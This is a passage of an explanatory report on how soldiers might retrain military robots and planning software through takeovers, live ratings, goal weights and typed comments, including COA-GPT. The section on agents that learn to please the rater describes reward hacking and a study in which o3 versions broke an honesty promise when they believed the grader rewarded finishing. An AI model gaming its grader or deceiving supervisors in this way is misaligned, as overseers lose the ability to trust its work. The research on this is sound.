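The timing looks more promising. Fitting settings to one intervention took less than an hour on the laptop that needed eight hours for a full demonstration, and training the context predictor took a few minutes. A unit could therefore record four takeovers in the afternoon and have new settings well before morning, with some of the night left to check them, even if the laptop worked through them one at a time. Fitting time is still an obstacle to using the method in the middle of a fight, and so is the way the takeovers were done.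 The researcher drove the robot back to the start of each problem before showing it the answer, which soldiers under fire can't do. Wang and colleagues left for future work the problem of learning from takeovers that begin where the robot is already stuck.

The unit would also need somewhere to run the software. Xiao and colleagues expect that a robot's own computer may be too weak, so the data may have to travel to another machine and back. In the field, the unit would have to carry the laptop or depend on a radio link that the enemy may be jamming.

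## Teaching a machine by rating it as it acts

Rating methods only require a person to watch a machine and signal how well it is doing. The software then changes the policy so that it earns better ratings. A soldier who has never flown a drone can't demonstrate a landing and would be a poor choice to take over partway through one, but can usually see that the drone is going to miss the pad. In the Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), Boyuan Chen, who directs a robotics laboratory at Duke University, compares the person to a sports coach, since many coaches have led players to a championship without having won one themselves.

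In the Jackal experiments, the robot used ratings only to choose among five ready-made lists of planner settings. Training a whole policy this way is much harder, because the network may have thousands of weights and a person can press a button only about once a second.

### Predicting the rating

The idea dates from 2009, when Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent continually updates a model, *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*), of the rating a person would give for action *a* in situation *s*. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating and looks no further ahead, because the person's ratings already take later consequences into account. Somebody who approves of a chess move has already thought about where it leads, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm may have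 to play many whole games to find out which moves win. A TAMER agent only has to fit its predictions to examples labelled with ratings, which is much quicker.

TAMER's original model was too simple to learn from images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), a project led from ARL, replaced it with a neural network. The team tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the agent's input was the two latest screens, or 51,200 numbers. Before collecting any ratings, they used screens from random play to train one network to compress each input to 100 numbers, so the ratings had to train only a small second network. The software also stored every rating, about a thousand per session, and kept learning from the stored ratings between new ones.

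People rate an action after it has happened, so the software has to estimate which action each rating refers to. Deep TAMER minimises *w* · (*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) − *h*)², where *h* is the person's rating, *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) is the predicted rating for action *a* in state *s*, and *w* is the probability that the person intended the rating for that action. Warnell and colleagues assumed that the delay was equally likely to be any value between 0.2 and 4 seconds. The software made about 20 decisions a second in the game, so each rating counted equally toward about 76 decisions, most of which had little to do with it. It therefore takes many ratings to identify the decisions that mattered.

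They also tried a distribution from earlier TAMER work that favoured delays of around half a second, and the agents learned less well. The trainers had been waiting to see how many pins fell, which took 2 to 4 seconds from the throw, so the delay came mostly from the task and only partly from people's reflexes. A robot's choice of route may take minutes to turn out well or badly, and a rating given at that point would fall outside any such window.

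Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised rating for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes. Six of the nine trainers finished with an agent that bowled better than they did. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and an earlier method that learned from recordings of human play also scored lower. This supports the coaching argument, though only for one simple game with four possible actions.

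### Rating as a comparison with habit

TAMER assumes that a person has a fixed opinion of each action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each participant watched three runs. In the first two, some people saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, some saw it take an acceptable but roundabout route, and some saw it take the best route. In the third, everyone saw the roundabout route.

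People rated the dog against what they had come to expect from it. All of them rated the same first step of the third run, on a scale from −50 to 50. Those who had watched the dog misbehave gave the step an average of +9.8, those who had seen the roundabout route gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this into a method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

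*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and then carries on as usual, and *V* is the total it can expect if it just carries on as usual. Suppose trampling the green squares is worth 2, the roundabout route 5 and the best route 8. While the dog usually tramples, the roundabout route has an advantage of 3, so the trainer should praise it. Once the dog usually takes the best route, the roundabout route has an advantage of −3, so the trainer should scold it. Each positive rating makes the recent actions more likely, and each negative one less likely. Once an action is habitual, its advantage is zero, so the trainer can stop rating without undoing the training.

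The group tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers rated it with a game controller. The researcher taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, and later praised it once for doing so again. The single press was weaker than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered the rating it predicted for staying still, and the robot drove off.

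COACH's guarantees are narrower than its name suggests. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that it can settle on poor behaviour under three plausible ways of rating, including ratings that match the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges under all three. COACH also needs someone to set the delay. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep networks, reports success with just over a second, though for a different task and with different trainers.

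### How GUIDE learns from a moving cursor

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that would work on harder tasks and for people who had never trained a machine. The work came from Chen's laboratory and ARL, which also partly funded it.

The person watches the agent on a screen and moves a mouse cursor over a scale that runs from bad to good. Each time the agent makes a decision, the software reads the cursor's position as a number between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that hovering distracts people less than finding the right button, and that it records degrees of approval that a choice between "good" and "bad" would lose.

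The software then shifts the whole stream of ratings back by a fixed amount. After trying the games themselves, the researchers chose two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games. This is simpler than the method in Deep TAMER, which spreads each press over a window of time, and it is possible because the ratings are continuous.

Next, the software adds the rating to whatever points the game itself awards:

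*r* = *r*_human + *r*_environment.

In one of the maze games, the agent loses a point at every step and gains ten when it finds a treasure. Until it finds the treasure, every step earns the same −1, so it cannot tell a good step from a bad one. When ratings are added to the score, a step into unexplored ground might earn −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and a step back into a dead end −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The agent can start learning from the difference immediately.

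DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses these sums to improve the policy. It estimates long-run totals, so a GUIDE agent looks ahead, unlike a TAMER agent. This also means that GUIDE treats a person's opinion as if it were points, which MacGlashan and colleagues had warned against.

While the person is rating, a second network learns to predict the ratings from what the agent sees and does. The software sets aside one run in five to check the predictions. When the person leaves, the second network supplies the ratings so the agent can keep training. The person's ten minutes of rating then shape a much longer session, provided that the network has learned to rate as the person would.

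### Fifty untrained teachers

Most earlier studies of live rating had fewer than ten participants, often including the researchers themselves. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) describes a test platform that Chen's group built to change this. The platform includes ready-made games, several ways to give feedback and a set of short cognitive tests, and it runs many sessions at once. In a trial, 50 people used it to train agents with an updated Deep TAMER within one week.

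The GUIDE study also recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. They rated agents in three games. One was a version of Bowling with continuous controls. In Find Treasure, the agent explored a maze that came into view only as it moved, and had 15 seconds to reach the treasure. In Hide-and-Seek, it had to catch a hider that ran away when approached. Each person rated for about ten minutes per game (five in Bowling, according to a later paper on the same data), and the stand-in then rated for ten more minutes.

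Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with the updated Deep TAMER and with two standard algorithms, one of them DDPG, that learned from the game's points alone. For the two maze games, they also ran DDPG with a reward that experts had written, which favored exploring and then getting closer to the target. They regarded this result as the best that an agent learning from ratings could achieve.

In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than that of DDPG without a person. It also reached the same level as the standard algorithms in half the training time. The average over all 50 teachers beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In Bowling, which was easier, GUIDE had only a slight advantage. (Duke's press article describes the 30 percent as a gain over earlier human-guided methods. In the paper it is the gain over the same algorithm without human help.)

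Much of the benefit seems to come from faster early learning. In Find Treasure, the rated agents were exploring more efficiently than the unaided agents after two minutes. The unaided agents later caught up in exploration but still succeeded less often. The early gain matters more to a unit with ten minutes for training than to a laboratory with a week. Agents trained with the expert-written reward still did best, so ratings are most useful when nobody has time to write a good reward, or when nobody knows how.

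In this study, the people who rated the agents changed the policy themselves, on a desktop computer with one powerful graphics card. But engineers had already chosen the game's points, the delay and the camera view, and the agent had an unlimited supply of harmless practice mazes.

### Better and worse teachers

Before rating anything, the participants took six tests. They lined up a ball by eye, clicked when the screen changed colour, predicted where a moving ball would go, mentally rotated shapes, fitted shapes together, and recognised a maze from a video of someone moving through it. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole, and their agents performed nearly as well as those trained with the expert-written reward. Overall, scores on the two shape tests best predicted how well a person's agent performed. In Hide-and-Seek, people with faster reflexes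 also trained better agents.

GUIDE's fixed delay may explain the reflex result. Each person gave about two ratings a second. If someone takes two seconds to react and the software is set for one, each rating is applied two decisions too late, and in a chase the situation may have changed by then. A short reaction test at the start of each session might fix this by setting the delay for each person.

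The strength of the link with test scores is unclear, because the overall correlation coefficient printed in the GUIDE paper lies outside the possible range of −1 to 1. In the CREW trial, Zhang and colleagues found a positive relationship in all three games, but it was statistically significant only in Find Treasure, and they declined to draw a general conclusion. A tired or bored participant would probably do badly at both the tests and the rating, so the scores may partly measure how attentive people were that day. An army that used the scores to select its teachers could exclude people who were just short of sleep.

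People also use rating scales differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants graded recorded clips of an agent's behaviour. Some used only four grades and others as many as twelve, and some reserved a grade for a single clip. A +0.6 from one soldier may therefore mean the same as a +0.2 from another, which matters if several soldiers teach the same machine.

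### When a teacher's standards move

A single person's ratings also change meaning over time. Someone teaching an agent to find treasure may be pleased at first that it moves at all, and ten minutes later be annoyed that it still wanders. GUIDE's stand-in learns by regression, so it predicts the one number that best fits all the ratings of similar behaviour.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the recordings of the 50 GUIDE participants. In one participant's sessions, they compared nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart and found that the person had rated them very differently. Such differences could be drift or random noise. The virtual-dog experiment is better evidence that standards rise with performance, because it changed only what people had seen before.

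Ji and Chen's remedy assumes that a person's standard stays roughly the same for a few seconds. Their software takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares each with every other, giving 45 pairs. In each pair, it records a preference for the stretch of behaviour with the higher rating, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the full range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1).

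A new stand-in then learns a score *r* for each stretch of behaviour with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of choices between two options:

*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred. If their scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. For pairs where neither was preferred, the target is 50 percent.

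Suppose a soldier is teaching a robot to search a building. Early on, the robot mostly stands still, and the soldier rates that +0.1 and wandering +0.6. Later the soldier expects more and rates wandering −0.2. Heading straight for the target now earns only +0.1, because the robot does it slowly.

| Behaviour | Early rating | Later rating | What regression learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | +0.1 | none | +0.1 |
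| Wandering | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Heading for the target | none | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Regression averages the two ratings of wandering to +0.2, the highest rating of the three behaviors. It also gives heading for the target a rating no higher than standing still. A robot that kept training with this stand-in would learn to wander.

Local comparison only compares ratings from the same window. In the early window, wandering is rated 0.5 higher than standing still. In the later window, heading for the target is rated 0.3 higher than wandering. Both gaps exceed the margin, so the scores rank heading for the target first, wandering second and standing still last, which matches the soldier's opinion throughout.

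This works because the soldier became stricter but still ranked the behaviours in the same order. Suppose instead that an enemy drone arrives overhead, and the soldier now prefers a robot that stands still to one that wanders. The soldier rated wandering higher in the early window and rates standing still higher in the later one, so the two comparisons cancel out and the stand-in learns that neither is better. The unit would then want the software to discard the old ratings. The ratings alone don't show whether the soldier has become stricter or the situation has changed, so somebody would have to tell the software.

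Ji and Chen's second measure deals with differences between people. They train a separate stand-in on each participant's comparisons, then run all 50 on every pair. If 40 of them rate the first stretch higher, the pair gets a label of roughly 0.8 instead of a plain yes. They then train a final stand-in on these labels.

With the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, local comparison alone beat GUIDE's regression in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, presumably because comparing careless ratings with one another does not correct them. Voting did best in both groups. In the two maze games, it even beat the expert-written reward that Zhang and colleagues had treated as a ceiling. Pooling everyone's comparisons to train one stand-in worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the mazes.

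These gains came after the people had left, during 15 more minutes of training in Bowling and 50 in the other games. Ji and Chen recruited nobody new and did not change the live part of the session. Their method uses far more teachers than a squad could supply, and the smallest group in their results has 15. Voting may even do harm when only one soldier has noticed something important, because the others will outvote them.

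### From a game to a patrol

No published trial appears to have had soldiers rate a machine live to retrain it. The GUIDE participants sat at a desk with nothing else to do, saw the whole explored part of the maze from above, and risked nothing if the agent failed.

Research on civilian robots doesn't fill the gap. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to train robots and researchers measured the effects on both the people and the robots. Half were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies did not recruit the robots' intended users. Only one study measured trust and one measured how safe people felt. The review lists stress among the factors researchers have neglected.

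Many researchers develop their methods without human teachers. *CueLearner* (2025) uses computer-generated feedback in nearly all of its experiments, because people could not supply enough, and uses feedback from a person only in a final navigation test on a real robot. Simulated teachers don't get bored or look away, so these results probably overstate how well a method would work with people, as the eight-person study of rating scales warns.

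Work on physical robots continues, but much of it uses teaching methods other than ratings. SpaceWar reports on a system called HUMAC, in which one person guided a team of robots in a real game of hide-and-seek by taking control at critical moments. After 40 minutes of guidance, the robots succeeded in 80 percent of physical tests. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a robot arm in words. They watched it in simulation because some of the methods under comparison made the arm move erratically. Teaching by ratings has a similar problem, because an agent that starts from nothing has to do bad things before anyone can disapprove of them. That is unacceptable in a two-tonne vehicle, though harmless in a maze.

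For this reason, rating makes more sense for refining a machine that already works. Coroiu and colleagues conclude that human feedback alone doesn't produce good robot behaviour, and that developers usually need to train the robot in simulation first. In ARL's Cycle-of-Learning plan, criticism also came last.

Coroiu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, relevant to how a busy person should give ratings. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted coloured objects while a robot carried crates around them. They could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot kept enough distance. One group rated whenever they liked, and the other answered a prompt after every third crate. The prompted group gave more ratings, about nine each compared with five, and reported no greater mental load. But 93 percent of their ratings were positive, compared with 78 percent in the other group, and their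 ratings were less informative about how safe they had felt.

The prompts appeared just after the robot had finished a delivery, so people may have rated it more generously. The robot did not learn from the ratings, so the experiment shows only how informative they were. Still, it suggests that a soldier who presses a button when they see something wrong gives better information than one who answers regular prompts. But busy people may not press anything. Coroiu and colleagues had to exclude four further participants who never gave a rating.

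Software therefore needs a rule for when the observer gives no rating. The Jackal researchers counted silence as approval. COACH makes no change without a rating, which is safer when the observer is distracted. GUIDE requires a rating at every decision, so if a soldier looked up at a noise with the cursor still on the scale, the software would presumably record the cursor's position as a rating. A field version would need a way to detect when the observer had stopped watching, and perhaps a button to discard the last ten seconds of ratings. It would also have to guard against false or hostile ratings.

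After the soldier stops giving ratings, GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE agents go on practising with the stand-in for ten to 50 minutes. A patrol robot can't do this unattended in a contested street, so the unit would need a simulation of the place, which somebody would have to build and keep up to date. Without one, the unit could use only the live part of the method. That may still be worth having, since a real robot learned simple behaviours in minutes with COACH, although its teacher was one of the method's inventors.

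### Agents that learn to please the rater

Training a machine on ratings teaches it whatever behaviour gets good ratings, which is close to good behaviour only if the rater notices everything that matters. Suppose soldiers rate a scout robot through its own camera. They will mark it down for jerky driving, which they can see, but not for crossing a skyline in view of the enemy, because the camera doesn't show how exposed the robot is. With enough ratings, the robot will learn to drive smoothly but won't learn to stay off skylines.

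Adding up ratings as points creates another problem. MacGlashan and colleagues describe "positive reward cycles", in which an agent learns to repeat a small success because that earns more praise than finishing the job. For example, a robot praised each time it approaches a doorway might back away and approach it again.

GUIDE's maze games happen to prevent an agent from gaining points by repeating a cycle of praised actions. The agent loses a point at every step and the highest rating is +1, so it can at most break even by dawdling, while finishing earns it ten points. An army that added ratings to the task score in the same way, but for a task without a time penalty, such as guarding a gate, would lose this protection. TAMER avoids such cycles because it never adds up future praise, and COACH avoids them because its ratings fade as a behaviour becomes a habit.

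The stand-in is another weak point. Once the person has left, the agent learns from a network's estimate of how that person would rate it, and long training will tend to find behaviour that the network rates too highly. Zhang and colleagues say that how their stand-in interprets behaviour is an open question. It would be sensible for a soldier to watch the agent again after its unattended practice, before the unit relies on it.

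These agents have no concept of a rater. Training shifts their small networks toward whatever behavior scored well. A more capable agent might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in language models, not robots, and used an automatic scoring process as the grader.

Reward seeking is hard to detect because a model trained to pursue a good grade behaves the same as one trained to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. The researchers therefore made two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while the company's leaders valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The more the copies' behavior then differed in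 the direction of what each had learned the grader rewarded, the more the model was seeking reward.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though its strength varied.

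Applying these percentages to a drone that learns from a few thousand cursor positions would be a stretch, but they are more relevant to planning programs built on language models, such as COA-GPT. If officers' ratings trained such a program over many rounds, it might learn to write plans that officers like rather than plans that work, and an officer who judged it by reading its plans would not notice. Højmark and colleagues point out that the usual remedy, training on more varied cases, may fail here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on those cases too. A unit would have to check the plans against something the raters do not decide, such as whether the planned fuel would get the vehicles to the objective.

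## Changing behaviour with instructions, goals and plans

Software has to infer what a person wants from ratings and demonstrations, then adjust the policy to match. A soldier who already knows what should change can often skip both steps by setting a limit, changing the weight of one goal relative to another, or giving an order in words. Because this requires no training, the machine can change its behaviour within seconds.

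In the formula *a* = *G*(*x*; *θ*), limits and goal weights are part of *θ*. The Jackal's software inferred such settings from a person's driving, but here the soldier sets them by hand. An order usually changes the goal, which is part of *x*, and leaves the rest of the machine unchanged.

### Two routes and one weight

A route planner works out a cost for each possible route and picks the cheapest. Suppose a supply robot can reach a platoon by a road or along a gully. The road takes 10 minutes, but for 4 of them an enemy on a nearby ridge could see the robot. The gully takes 16 minutes, with 1 minute in view. The planner uses the formula

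cost = minutes of travel + *w* × minutes in view,

and the soldier sets the weight *w*.

| Weight *w* | Cost of road | Cost of gully | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 17 | road |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | either |
| 3 | 22 | 19 | gully |

The weight, *w*, is the number of minutes of delay the soldier will accept to avoid one minute in view. The gully takes 6 minutes longer and saves 3 minutes in view, so the choice changes at *w* = 2. Raising *w* from 1 to 1.9 has no effect, but raising it above 2 sends the robot through the gully. A soldier who saw only a slider marked "concealment" might think it was broken. Showing the planned route next to the slider would help.

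The planner will never choose some sensible routes, whatever the weight. Say there is also a track through an orchard that takes 14 minutes, 3 of them in view. Its cost is 14 + 3*w*. The road has a lower cost whenever *w* is below 4, and the gully does whenever *w* is above 1, so the planner will never choose the orchard. A soldier who wants this compromise has to set a limit instead, such as the fastest route with no more than 3 minutes in view. But if the soldier allows only 30 seconds in view, no route qualifies and the robot stays where it is, whereas a weight always produces some route, even a bad one.

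Neither setting helps if the planner's map of what the enemy can see is wrong. If enemy observers have moved to another hill, somebody has to correct the map.

Limits also work for plans that involve many units. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that improves a staff's draft plan by rescheduling its tasks. The user chooses which tasks the tool may move and sets the earliest and latest start for each. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies plans and keeps the better ones, then searches within those limits. The tool's developers reported that its recommendations were as good as an expert's.

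Changing a weight takes effect immediately only if the machine makes a new plan each time. If it has learned a policy from rewards, changing the reward does nothing until someone retrains it. Goecks and colleagues cite a simulated battle in which changing the discount factor *γ*, which reduces the value of later rewards, changed which principles of war the agent's tactics followed, but only after the agent had trained with the new value.

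Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University go further in *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense. They argue that approving a strike comes too late to give a human real control, because by then algorithms have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They want commanders to build their intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that apply throughout the operation. The two-route example supports part of their case, since whoever sets *w* has more control over the robot's route than someone who only approves its departure. However, they report no test and don't explain how to turn an intention such as "avoid a fight in the village" into a number.

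### Orders in ordinary language

Words can express that intention easily, and ARL has spent years working out how a robot could act on them. *Navigating to Success in Multi-Modal Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes an exercise in which people searched a remote site by talking to a Jackal robot over a push-to-talk link. They had a map, could ask for photographs, and got replies as text. Two hidden experimenters operated the robot. The first decided whether each instruction was clear enough to act on and rewrote it in a stricter form for the second, who moved the robot. "Have a look in the room on the left" might become "turn left 90 degrees, move forward two metres, send a photo".

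*SCOUT* (2024) describes how researchers gradually replaced the first experimenter over four experiments. This person typed replies in the first experiment and clicked buttons to send standard ones in the second. The third moved the exercise to a simulated copy of the site. In the fourth, software recognised the speech and managed the whole conversation, having learned from recordings of the first two experiments, but a hidden person still drove the robot with a joystick. The experiments therefore tested whether software could handle the conversation, but not whether a robot could carry out the resulting instructions.

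Robots have difficulty interpreting orders because people can phrase them in countless ways, while a robot has a fixed set of actions. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024) suggests that language models could translate such orders into actions the robot can perform, and could also supply general knowledge about objects it has not encountered before. According to an Army Research Laboratory announcement, the laboratory had connected generative AI to robots by April 2025. Phil Osteen, a researcher there, said they had demonstrated a system for real-time, two-way exchanges between people and robots. The robots could report battle damage and mission progress in ordinary language. The announcement gives no success rate, so it does not show how often a robot gets an order right.

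*Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Rivet envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent, which then commands the robots and drones. This would add another layer between the soldier and the machines, and each layer would have to interpret the order again.

### How well language models direct robots

Tests on civilian tasks give a better idea of current ability. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine leading models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a head camera. The models wrote and ran code to direct it, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten household and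 industrial tasks. With partial credit, it scored 71 out of 100, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 57.5.

All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but they were bad at grasping. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 trials they put only five dishes in a dishwasher. This suggests that telling a robot to go somewhere and look is much closer to practical military use than telling it to load ammunition. However, the warehouse was simulated, with no mud and nobody trying to deceive the robot.

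Longer jobs are harder because one failed step can spoil the rest. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that on LADDER, a benchmark from NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, the best models succeeded only about a third of the time at tasks with eight to ten consecutive actions. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that in Robots' Last Exam, published on 28 November 2026, none of nine models finished any of 16 complete jobs, such as preparing a drink, when controlling a simulated robot's body. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five when it controlled free-floating grippers instead.

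How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on the software between the model and the motors. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. In a separate test on physical robot arms, the evaluation firm Robocurve gave Astra tools to set movement speeds and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports that, with the same model, successes at standing three bottles upright rose from five in ten to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

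This favours using a language model to choose the goal and leaving the driving to conventional software. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the original Astra had to pause for seconds between movements and was far too large to run on board a robot. A pause of a few seconds matters little before a robot sets off, but could be disastrous halfway across a road. And if jamming cuts the link to the large model, the robot needs onboard software that can at least stop it safely or finish the last order.

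### A planning program that takes comments

Language models are better suited to writing plans, because this requires no grasping. A course of action, or COA, is a candidate plan that gives each unit its task, and a staff usually prepares several for the commander to choose from. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to draft COAs. They relied on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text it is given without changing its weights.

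The program starts from a standing prompt that explains its job and the form a plan must take. The prompt includes only a few lines of doctrine, which name types of manoeuvre, attack and defence. The planner then supplies the objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units with their positions. One version also takes a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

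Within seconds, the program produces a named plan with a short explanation and one command for every friendly unit. Each command tells the unit either to move to a point on the map, fighting anything it meets on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Software draws the commands as arrows on a map. The planner types a comment, the model writes a new plan, and they repeat this until the planner approves. Goecks and Waytowich say the whole process takes a few minutes.

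Goecks and Waytowich tested the program in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. In the scenario, called TigerClaw, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A side earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the program and simulated each plan ten times.

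COA-GPT was compared with a human expert, who played 15 times, and with earlier agents that had learned the scenario by reinforcement learning. The strongest of those agents had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn it. COA-GPT had no training on the scenario, yet its text-only version outscored all of the agents on average before anyone had commented on its plans. The version with the satellite image matched the agents at first and overtook them after one comment. Comments also made the scores more consistent. The best version finished 3.4 percent below the human expert's average.

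COA-GPT did less well on casualties. It destroyed about as many enemy units as the other programs but lost more of its own, even after the comments. The human expert destroyed the most enemy units and had the fewest losses. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT did worse because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the other programs and the human expert could direct their units throughout the battle.

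The score depends on a choice of weights, like the one between the road and the gully. Losing a friendly unit exactly cancels out destroying an enemy one. If a commander counted friendly losses double, COA-GPT would fall further behind the human. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a case study of COA-GPT in a Marine Corps University journal, warns against relying too heavily on such numbers and recalls the "body count" that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used in Vietnam.

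The results are also limited because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs of each version amount to tests of only five different plans. Another limitation is that the person gave the same two comments every time. The first told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second sent the scout to a named bridge, split most of the other units into two groups, directed them at the enemy's artillery and specified which game command to use. The person had therefore done much of the planning. The test shows that the program can turn a detailed instruction into orders for 16 units, but not how well it handles the much vaguer comments that planners will often give.

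### COA-GPT with soldiers

The experimental version that ARL took to Fort Irwin in July 2026 has an interface, built with Hyssos Tech, that lets leaders draw on a shared map as well as type. According to ARL, it is meant to help with what Marathe considers a major obstacle, communicating intent to machines across a scattered team. Drawing an arrow over a bridge clearly identifies which bridge the commander means, but doesn't convey why it matters.

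The team runs regular experiments with soldiers, but its July announcement includes no results from them. According to the announcement, researchers will next study how generative AI changes the work of planning staffs and which skills planners will need. A planner can change the plan within minutes by typing a comment, but changes to the program itself still go through ARL's team, even though the program's components are designed to be easy to swap.

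Experience with other tools is mixed. In a US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools drafted courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Picking the best tool afterwards somewhat overstates AI's advantage, and the scenario was of a kind that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. An Army brigade staff, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, described a more modest role for AI. It "took a back seat" when the staff developed courses of action, but it kept their documents consistent and raised awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

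### Planning with many people and many machines

COA-GPT's published test had one commenter and one battle, but a real headquarters has dozens of people who disagree, change shifts and lose contact with one another. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) sets out the research needed to handle these conditions. The team was mostly from ARL and included both creators of COA-GPT. Interactive machine learning is the team's term for methods that let people guide a learning program through instructions, demonstrations or feedback. Command and control is the military's term for making decisions and directing forces.

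They propose research on algorithms that plan with people in complex situations, on teams of people and AI, and on making both work at different scales. Among the problems they consider unsolved are the following:

- **Mixed kinds of input.** One planner may demonstrate a correction, another may rank two plans and a third may forbid a route. Researchers don't yet know how to combine these smoothly in one system.
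- **Several people at once.** Most methods learn from one person, or treat everyone's feedback as if it came from one person. A program needs some way to handle contradictory advice, and to pass on a vital warning that only one or two people have given.
- **Levels of command.** Most studies of layered planning have only two levels, and people give feedback at just one of them. An army has many more.
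- **Broken communications.** Existing methods allow for simple restrictions, such as delayed messages, but not for the patchy and unpredictable contact of a war.
- **Changing time and staff.** A program might have days to plan or only minutes, and might suddenly have two people to consult when it had been relying on many.

Trust is another problem. Madison and colleagues note that explanations can help people judge when to rely on an AI system, but can mislead them if unsuited to the task. They also want systems to keep what they have learned when staff rotate. The version of COA-GPT published in 2024 could not do this.

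The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It predicted small applications within five years and more advanced systems by 2040. That timeline, which looks slow compared with the progress of language models since 2024, also allowed for military testing and security rules that better models don't remove.

### Orders with two meanings

Instructions appeal to soldiers mainly because they need no data, training run or specialist. A typed comment may also record why a soldier wanted a change, whereas a joystick takeover shows only what the soldier did. If the software saves the comment with the old and new plans, the next shift can see what changed.

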